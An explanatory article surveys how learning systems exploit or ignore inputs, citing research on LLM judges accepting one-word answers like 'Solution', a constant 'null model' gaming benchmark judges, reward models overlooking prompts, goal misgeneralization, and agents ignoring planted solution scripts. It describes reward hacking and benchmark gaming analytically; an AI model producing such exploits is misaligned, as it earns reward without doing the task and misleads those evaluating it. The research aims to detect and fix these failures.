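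*Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement between the answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it. Its accuracy stayed stable in tests where the accuracy of ordinary majority voting declined sharply. But a model that answers "1" to everything also agrees with itself on rephrased questions, so the method worked in those tests but isn't guaranteed to work. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same point about refinements of majority voting in general, which reduce the problem but still base the reward on the model's own answers.

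### Judges that accept an empty answer

When correct answers can take many forms, developers often use a second language model as a judge. It reads the question, the response and a reference answer, and replies yes or no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in this method that they found when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to stock openings of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, consistently accepted them.

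The table shows how often each judge accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct response. The last row is for a judge that Zhao and colleagues trained to resist such responses.

| Judge | Mixed subjects | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.2% | 72.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 19.6% | 25.4% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
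| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 35.9% | 10.2% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the largest Qwen judge, a policy that tries to solve the AIME problems would have to get more than 90% of them right to earn as much reward as it would by outputting this one word. The incentive to output the word instead is therefore greatest on problems the policy rarely solves. These figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how often current judges make the same mistake.

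Within the Qwen2.5 family, the larger judges, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, accepted more empty responses than those with 7 to 14 billion, which had fairly low error rates and good judgement. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's.

Hiding the question from the 72-billion-parameter judge cut its average acceptance rate over ten empty responses from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. One possible reason is that a capable judge that sees the question works out its own answer and compares that, instead of the response, with the reference. On NaturalReasoning the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and Zhao and colleagues caution that judges often need the question for general reasoning tasks. Having the judge reason step by step and vote over five verdicts lowered the overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the largest model but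 raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

To train the resistant judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge accepted empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. An earlier judge trained only on the ordinary examples had an average rate of 1.1%, so the additional examples mainly helped in the cases where its rate was much higher, up to 11.5%. The ten test responses were not in the training data, so this is a fair test of generalisation. Training a policy against the judge would be a harder test, because the policy could find other phrases that the judge wrongly accepts.

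#### The null model

Constant responses had already earned high scores from automatic judges in public benchmarks. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) introduced a "null model" that returns the same text for every instruction. It scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench and 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each response with one from a reference model, its length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%. Researchers designed the text to exploit the judges, so the result shows that a high-scoring constant output existed, but not that ordinary training would find it. It is unclear whether the three benchmarks have been repaired. A convincing repair would have to work against newly designed constant responses as well as the published one.

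### Reward models that overlook the prompt

A reward model gives each response a numerical score instead of a verdict. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The standard method models the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as

1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that a reward model can learn to score preferred responses above rejected ones without using the prompt. Different training examples usually contain different pairs of responses, so the model can widen the gap in each pair from the responses alone, for instance from their length. In the extreme case, the reward for prompt x and response y is r(x,y) = f(x) + g(y), and the same response scores highest for every prompt. Similarly, a critic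 that adds separate terms for the observation and the action ranks the same action highest for every observation.

Mao and colleagues tested a published reward model by replacing the prompt of each pair with others from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values. To measure the problem, they split each gap into a part that depends only on the responses and a part that depends on the prompt. The prompt-free part is the number d for which

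average over prompts of 1 / (1 + e^(−(gap − d))) = 1/2.

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce the two responses. If two prompts are equally likely and their gaps are 3 and 1, then d is 2, and the prompt contributes +1 in one case and −1 in the other. If the gaps are 3 and −3, d is 0, so the preference depends entirely on the prompt.

Mao and colleagues' training method updates the reward model on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and puts the others back for later use. They report that it outperformed strong baselines. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead trains a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from the response. The best version distinguished original responses from stylistic rewrites with the same content 87.7% of the time. This suggests that the decoder is sensitive to style, but it doesn't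 show that a policy trained with its help would depend more on the prompt.

Other tests suggest that reward models do use the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. Removing the question lowered the average score by only 0.4 points, but substituting a question from another problem lowered it more than any other change. A solution often repeats the facts of its problem, so the model may be able to score it without the question and still detect when the two don't match. *Poolwise* (2026) finds that whether a response is paired with its own prompt affects the score 4 to 18 times as much as the choice of response does.

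These findings are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues, who measured the gap between two responses' scores rather than the scores themselves. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 with their own prompt, and −1 and −3 with an unrelated one. The wrong prompt lowers each score by 6 points, but the gap is still 2. With such a reward model, a policy that gave the same response to every prompt would lose those 6 points on almost all of them, so it would not be optimal. But a policy trained with this reward model might still learn to give every response the same general features, such as extra length, whether or not they suit the prompt.

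### One mode of reasoning for every question

Some models first choose how to answer, for example directly or after long reasoning. This choice can become the same for every question while the answers still depend on the question.

Making the same choice for every input can earn the most reward. With plain GRPO, the model in *ARM* (2025) used long reasoning for every task, although it could also answer directly, reason briefly or write code. If the reward depends only on correctness and long reasoning is at least as accurate as the alternatives, always reasoning at length is optimal. *ARM* changes GRPO to give extra reward to formats that are rare among the attempts at a question, so the model keeps trying them. The resulting responses were about half as long as with plain GRPO, at similar accuracy. Its successor, *ARM2* (2025), also penalises length. This changes which choice is optimal,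 because a short correct answer earns more than a long one.

*Thinkless* (2025) traces a constant choice to the training algorithm instead. The model's first token selects short or long reasoning. Standard GRPO divides each token's contribution by response length, so this token counts for a twentieth as much in a 4,000-token response as in a 200-token one.

A simplified calculation shows how an early preference can feed itself. Let p be the probability of choosing the short mode. Let a_S and a_L be the success rates of the short and long modes, and let L_S and L_L be their lengths. If GRPO subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average push towards the short mode is proportional to

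p(1 − p)(a_S − a_L) · [(1 − p)/L_S + p/L_L].

The direction depends on which mode currently succeeds more often. If the model doesn't yet distinguish between kinds of question, a success on easy questions also changes which mode it chooses on hard ones. As p approaches 0 or 1, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks because the model rarely tries one of the two modes. The model then has little chance to discover questions on which that mode would do better, and it gets little practice at using it.

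The lengths above make a preference for short reasoning harder to reverse than a preference for long reasoning. The bracket is 0.000725 when the model chooses the short mode 90% of the time and 0.004525 when it chooses it 10% of the time. For the same difference in success, the push back towards long reasoning in the first case is therefore about a sixth as strong as the push back towards short reasoning in the second.

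*Thinkless* removes this imbalance by training the first token separately from the rest of the response, with its own weight. The choice of weight still matters, because a higher weight made the model shift towards short answers earlier.

Small biases can also favour longer reasoning. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), the responses that GRPO reinforced resembled the model's thinking mode more than those it penalised did. A single update moved the model slightly towards that mode, but this doesn't establish where a full run would end.

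#### When a model stops reasoning

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, observed a drift towards no reasoning at all. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no judgements for Netflix, such as whether a user's query was sensitive. After about 70 steps of GRPO, its responses shortened abruptly. Dong and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding longer reasoning:

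| Training on the query task | F1 score | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | about 300 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 0.749 | about 170 |
| Bonus for length, without limit | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Penalty for falling short of a target length | 0.760 | about 990 |
| Bonus for length up to a target, for correct answers only | 0.851 | about 980 |

The F1 score averages performance on the "yes" and "no" cases, with 1 as the maximum. The unlimited bonus made the model repeat nonsense until it ran out of space, and the penalty made it write filler before guessing. Only the model trained with the bonus for correct answers did substantially better than the untrained model. Its responses were almost the same length as those of the model trained with the penalty, so length alone can't explain the difference between them.

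Dong and colleagues attribute the collapse to guessing, which they argue earns at least as much reward as reasoning. This explanation fits one of their other tasks, where the untrained model scored 0.544 without reasoning and 0.539 with it. It fits the query task less well, since the untrained model scored 0.748 without reasoning and 0.805 with it. When the model stopped reasoning on that task, it lost performance it already had, which points to a failure of learning rather than an optimal response to the reward.

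The collapsed model was also still reading the queries. It scored 0.749, and a policy that always gives the same verdict can't score above 0.5 on this measure, because its F1 is zero on one of the two classes.

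## Why does an agent use some inputs and ignore others?

An agent can respond well to one part of its input and ignore another. Often, other inputs already predicted the ignored part during training, so the agent gained little or nothing by using it. The fault appears only when the other inputs no longer predict it. Agents that communicate can also settle into ignoring each other's messages, and language-model agents often ignore useful information they weren't looking for.

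### How much a redundant input can add

The clearest cases come from robots that take instructions. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer", and outputs movements. The robot models discussed here learned mostly by imitation, which makes the actions in recorded demonstrations more probable without using rewards.

Let S be the scene, L the instruction and A the demonstrator's action. Imitation training minimises the average of −log p(A), where p(A) is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated action. The lowest average the model can reach is H(A|S,L) if it uses both inputs and H(A|S) if it ignores the instruction. Ignoring the instruction therefore costs

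H(A|S) − H(A|S,L) = I(L;A|S).

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the cost also equals

I(L;A|S) = H(L|S) − H(L|A,S) ≤ H(L|S).

The inequality holds because H(L|A,S) can't be negative. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why robots ignore instructions. H(L|S) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. If the scene determines the instruction, H(L|S) is zero, and a model that ignores the instruction can fit the demonstrations perfectly well.

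Suppose each scene goes with one instruction in 95% of demonstrations and with another in 5%. Then

H(L|S) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits,

so ignoring the instruction costs at most 0.286 bits. The same limit applies to a whole demonstration if the model can see what has happened so far, because after a few movements the position of the arm shows which task is under way. Over 100 steps, the cost averages less than 0.003 bits per step.

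A model that always performs the common task fails every time someone gives the rare instruction, but the training penalty is small, so this failure can go unnoticed.

When the scene determines the instruction in the training data, a model that uses the instruction and one that ignores it fit the data equally well. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as the network's design and what it learned earlier. Lian and colleagues conclude that a bound near zero prevents a model from learning any further link between instruction and action. That conclusion is too strong, because the bound covers only the combinations of scene and instruction that occur in training.

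### Robots that ignore the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without instructions and compared the success rates.

| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

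In the first three LIBERO sets, each scene goes with only one task. In the Goal set, several tasks share a scene, so the robot needs the instruction to tell which one to do. The set has ten tasks, and 9.8% is about what a robot would score by guessing the task without reading the instruction.

These results show where a robot can succeed without instructions, but not that the ordinary model ignored them. That model scored 97.4% on the Goal set, where the scene alone doesn't determine the task, so it must have been following the instructions there.

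Lian and colleagues also trained on recordings of real robots. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these values comparable, although the loss without instructions is about 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary model succeeded 55.2% of the time.

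Their remedy adds a term to the training objective that increases when the model's internal code for the action makes the instruction easier to recover than it is from the image alone. This raised success in SimplerEnv to 66.5%. With perfect measurement, the average advantage over the image alone is again I(L;A|S), so the method still needs some scenes that appear with more than one instruction.

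Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe another imbalance in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*. A demonstration with 100 frames contains 100 images and 100 actions but only one instruction. The instruction isn't redundant, but reading it helps only a little on each frame. They first train the robot to propose sensible actions from images alone, then teach it to choose among them using the instruction.

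*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, applies two-stage training to larger models. On a pick-and-place benchmark, training the same design in two stages instead of one raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, and from 34% to 58% when the surroundings were unfamiliar too.

Xu and colleagues also used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that separates inputs that always agreed in training. One test swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction. Another keeps the scene and changes the requested object. The table shows success rates averaged over four sets of tasks.

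| Model | Objects moved | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π₀ | 0% | 0% |
| π₀.₅ | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, with the whole model fine-tuned | 27% | 28% |

LangForce handled new requests better than π₀.₅ but did worse when objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies too heavily on the instruction and neglects visual input. They attribute the success rates of zero for OpenVLA and π₀ to shortcuts that bypass language. But a success rate of zero can't establish this, because a robot that responds to the instruction but moves to the wrong place also fails.

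### Robots that follow the instruction to the wrong place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (November 2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five of the models, including π₀, almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π₀.₅, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

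A robot could return to the old place because the scene is familiar or because the instruction is familiar. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues left a scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the original target, so the instruction hardly affected them. The three π models (π₀, π₀-FAST and, in most episodes, π₀.₅) went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training demonstrations, even though it was now somewhere else.

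The bound explains this fault too, with the roles reversed. If P is the position of the requested object, then

I(P;A|L) ≤ H(P|L).

If the butter is in the same place in every demonstration of "pick up the butter", the instruction alone determines the butter's position. Training then doesn't penalise the robot for not looking for the butter, though the robot may still use its camera to guide the arm.

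In π₀.₅, the network contained information about the object's new position. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the words naming it to its new location rose from 0% to 30%. The instruction can affect the robot's movements directly, or through the image by marking the named object there. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway separately and counted how often the robot reached the moved object, using a stricter criterion than before.

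| Pathway blocked | Moved object reached, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

General damage to the network could explain the drop to zero, but not why blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the successes. With the objects in their usual places, the robot still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct pathway, so the pathway was almost unnecessary in familiar scenes, and it was harmful in changed ones.

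The remedy needs no retraining. While the model generates a movement, the remedy blocks each pathway to estimate its contribution, then strengthens the image pathway's contribution and subtracts the direct pathway's. On the LIBERO-PRO object tasks with moved objects, this raised π₀.₅'s success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. It can't help a model that no longer tracks the object, such as π₀, where blocking either pathway never led the robot to the moved object.

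### The coin that was always on the right

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can ignore an input if they can earn the same reward without it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent could earn the full reward by running right, without observing the coin.

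When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. They still avoided obstacles and enemies, so they were responding to most of the screen. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, because the agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one.

A raw score can hide the fact that an agent ignores the coin, because an agent running right often hits it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may arise because the standard agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

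The critic had also learned to ignore the coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding or removing the coin did not discernibly change them. The policy did not simply copy the critic's error, though. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall every one of the 114 times it got there.

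Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask for help in unfamiliar situations in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their analysis suggests that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent can't use that state to detect that the coin has moved. π₀.₅, by contrast, had located the moved object but mostly didn't go to it.

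A little variety in training can be enough to make an agent use the coin. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, even though an agent that ignored the coin but still collected it in 55.5% of those levels would lose only about 0.9% of the total reward (2% of 44.5%). In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

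The amount of variety an agent needs depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, and the agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. Galozy's recurrent networks gradually lost their dependence on the clue even when the rarer situation made up 2% of cases.

When two visual cues always occur together in training, the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns to follow, so the result depends on the network's own tendencies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to seek the colour more than the shape.

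### Imitators that repeat the last action

An agent's own previous action can make the rest of its observations look redundant. Suppose an expert driver switches between brake and throttle on 1% of time steps, with the same probability from either pedal. The entropy of the next action given the previous one is then 0.081 bits, so the camera images can add at most 0.081 bits of information about the next action. An imitator that always repeats the previous action is right 99% of the time, but it never starts again after stopping at a red light.

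In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem. They trained imitators on six simulated robot tasks and gave each one the last two observations, from which it could infer the previous action. In every task, past actions predicted the imitator's next action more accurately than they predicted the expert's. For the humanoid, the error in predicting the imitator's actions was about a fortieth of the error in predicting the expert's.

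A model that predicts demonstrations better can still behave worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes an earlier driving experiment that compared models with and without access to their past positions. The model with past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

Wen and colleagues reduce the problem by training the network to discard information about the previous action, except information that also helps predict the next one. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a driving benchmark that pairs the same one-second history with several destinations, so that continuing as before is often wrong. They report that combining imitation with reinforcement learning made driving safer and more adaptable than imitation alone.

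### Messages that no one uses

In all these cases, other inputs made the ignored input redundant. A message between two agents can go unused even when nothing else could supply the information, because each agent adapts to the other. If the sender's messages are random, the receiver does best to ignore them, and then every message earns the sender the same reward, so it has no reason to make them informative.

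A slight improvement by either agent often fails to break this deadlock. Suppose two agents play the lamp game together, where only the sender can see the lamp and only the receiver can press a button. The lamp is red 60% of the time, so a receiver that always presses left scores 0.6. If the sender names the correct colour with probability q, a receiver that follows the messages scores q. The receiver therefore gains by following the messages only if q exceeds 0.6, even though messages that are right 55% of the time carry some information.

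*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) argues that if a task has a single, deterministic best policy without communication, the receiver should ignore any messages that are close enough to random. An entropy bonus on the messages worsens the problem by pushing the sender back towards randomness.

They broke the deadlock by adding two training terms. The signalling term encourages the sender to vary its messages across situations but keep them fairly consistent within each one. The listening term encourages the receiver to act differently when it gets messages than when it gets none. The table shows how often training led to useful communication in 50 runs per setting. In the digit task, the sender and receiver each see one handwritten digit, and the receiver must give the sum. In Treasure Hunt, one agent can find the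 treasure efficiently, but only the other can reach it.

| Extra terms | Digit task | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening only | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling only | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver didn't help in the digit task. Eccles and colleagues explain that, for a fixed receiver, the most influential message is the same whatever digit the sender sees. The terms that did help don't guarantee a good code. In Treasure Hunt, the sender often reported on only one of the four tunnels.

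Even when an agent's messages are informative, the other agent may not be using them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents that exchanged messages before acting in games with random payoffs, which both agents could see. In the smallest games, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202. It was still 0.198 when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery, throughout training.

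The correlation arose because the same hidden layers produced both the message and the action. With separate networks, the correlation fell to 0.028. Changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The messages were also redundant here, because the visible payoffs predicted the other agent's action about as well without them.

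### Agents that find the answer and don't use it

Language-model agents can miss information they have just displayed on screen. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (software repair), the solution was a script in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld (everyday tasks such as managing email), it was a command whose description said it returned the complete solution.

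The table shows the share of all attempts in which each agent saw the script or command, and the share in which the agent then used it in any way.

| Model | Terminal-Bench, saw / used | SWE-Bench, saw / used | AppWorld, saw / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

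Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they find. This is true on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and the fine-tuned Command A used about 63% of the solutions they saw. All three models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

#### Tools, reasoning and prompts

Giving the agents a dedicated file editor in addition to the command line made them use the solution less often in all four combinations of model and agent software. The smallest drop was from 21.5% to 19.0% of attempts, and the largest was from 11.1% to 5.4%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing without first looking around. Removing the editor would be a poor remedy, because it also raised success on ordinary tasks.

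Increasing reasoning effort had a larger effect. As gpt-oss-120b went from low to high effort, its use of the solution rose from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17% on SWE-Bench, but stayed below 1% on AppWorld. An instruction to explore and investigate every file raised use on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. It also raised success on the original tasks, which had no planted solution, from 40.0% to 44.5%, so exploring has some value in ordinary work.

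#### Narrow fine-tuning

Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A on successful attempts at either AppWorld tasks or a broader set of terminal tasks. On the unmodified AppWorld benchmark, the model trained on AppWorld solved more tasks in one attempt (43.8% against 34.7%) but slightly fewer within ten attempts (62.0% against 64.3%). It was also less likely to use the planted solution at least once in ten attempts (26.9% against 41.5%).

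On Terminal-Bench, the narrowly trained model used the solution less often mainly because it found the solution less often. Both models used the solution about 62% to 63% of the time once they had seen it.

The proposed explanation is that tool outputs in training examples always fit the expert's plan, so a model trained on them learns to fetch the information it expects and never needs to change its plan in response to anything else. This resembles the redundancy in the robot data, but Engländer and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly. Three attempts to fine-tune models to use unexpected information failed, including one that removed files and later restored them partway through a task.

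#### Could the agents be behaving well?

An agent that does not use a planted answer may be doing what its developers want. Running a script called "solution" could count as cheating, and an agent that runs any script it finds is easy to attack.

Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' written reasoning in attempts where they saw a solution but didn't use it. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents stated a preference for solving the task themselves in at most 4.9% of these attempts for any model and benchmark. Much more often, they never mentioned the solution or mentioned it only in passing. Renaming the script to "README.md", a name with no hint of cheating, barely changed how often agents used it on Terminal-Bench (37.5% against 37.1%).

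This evidence makes deliberate refusal unlikely as the main explanation, but it can't rule out a trained habit of leaving such files alone, because a habit need not appear in the written reasoning. Longer reasoning could help an agent notice the solution or override a habit, so the increase with reasoning effort is compatible with both explanations.

Prompting the agent to reflect when it first saw the solution raised its use of the solution from 37% to 53%, and telling it to run the script raised use to 95%. This shows that the agents could use the solution, but both prompts may also have seemed to give them permission to use it. A clearer test would plant information that is useful and plainly legitimate to use, such as a note that a program's settings have changed. An agent that ignored such a note would be missing information it needed, and avoiding cheating could not be the reason.
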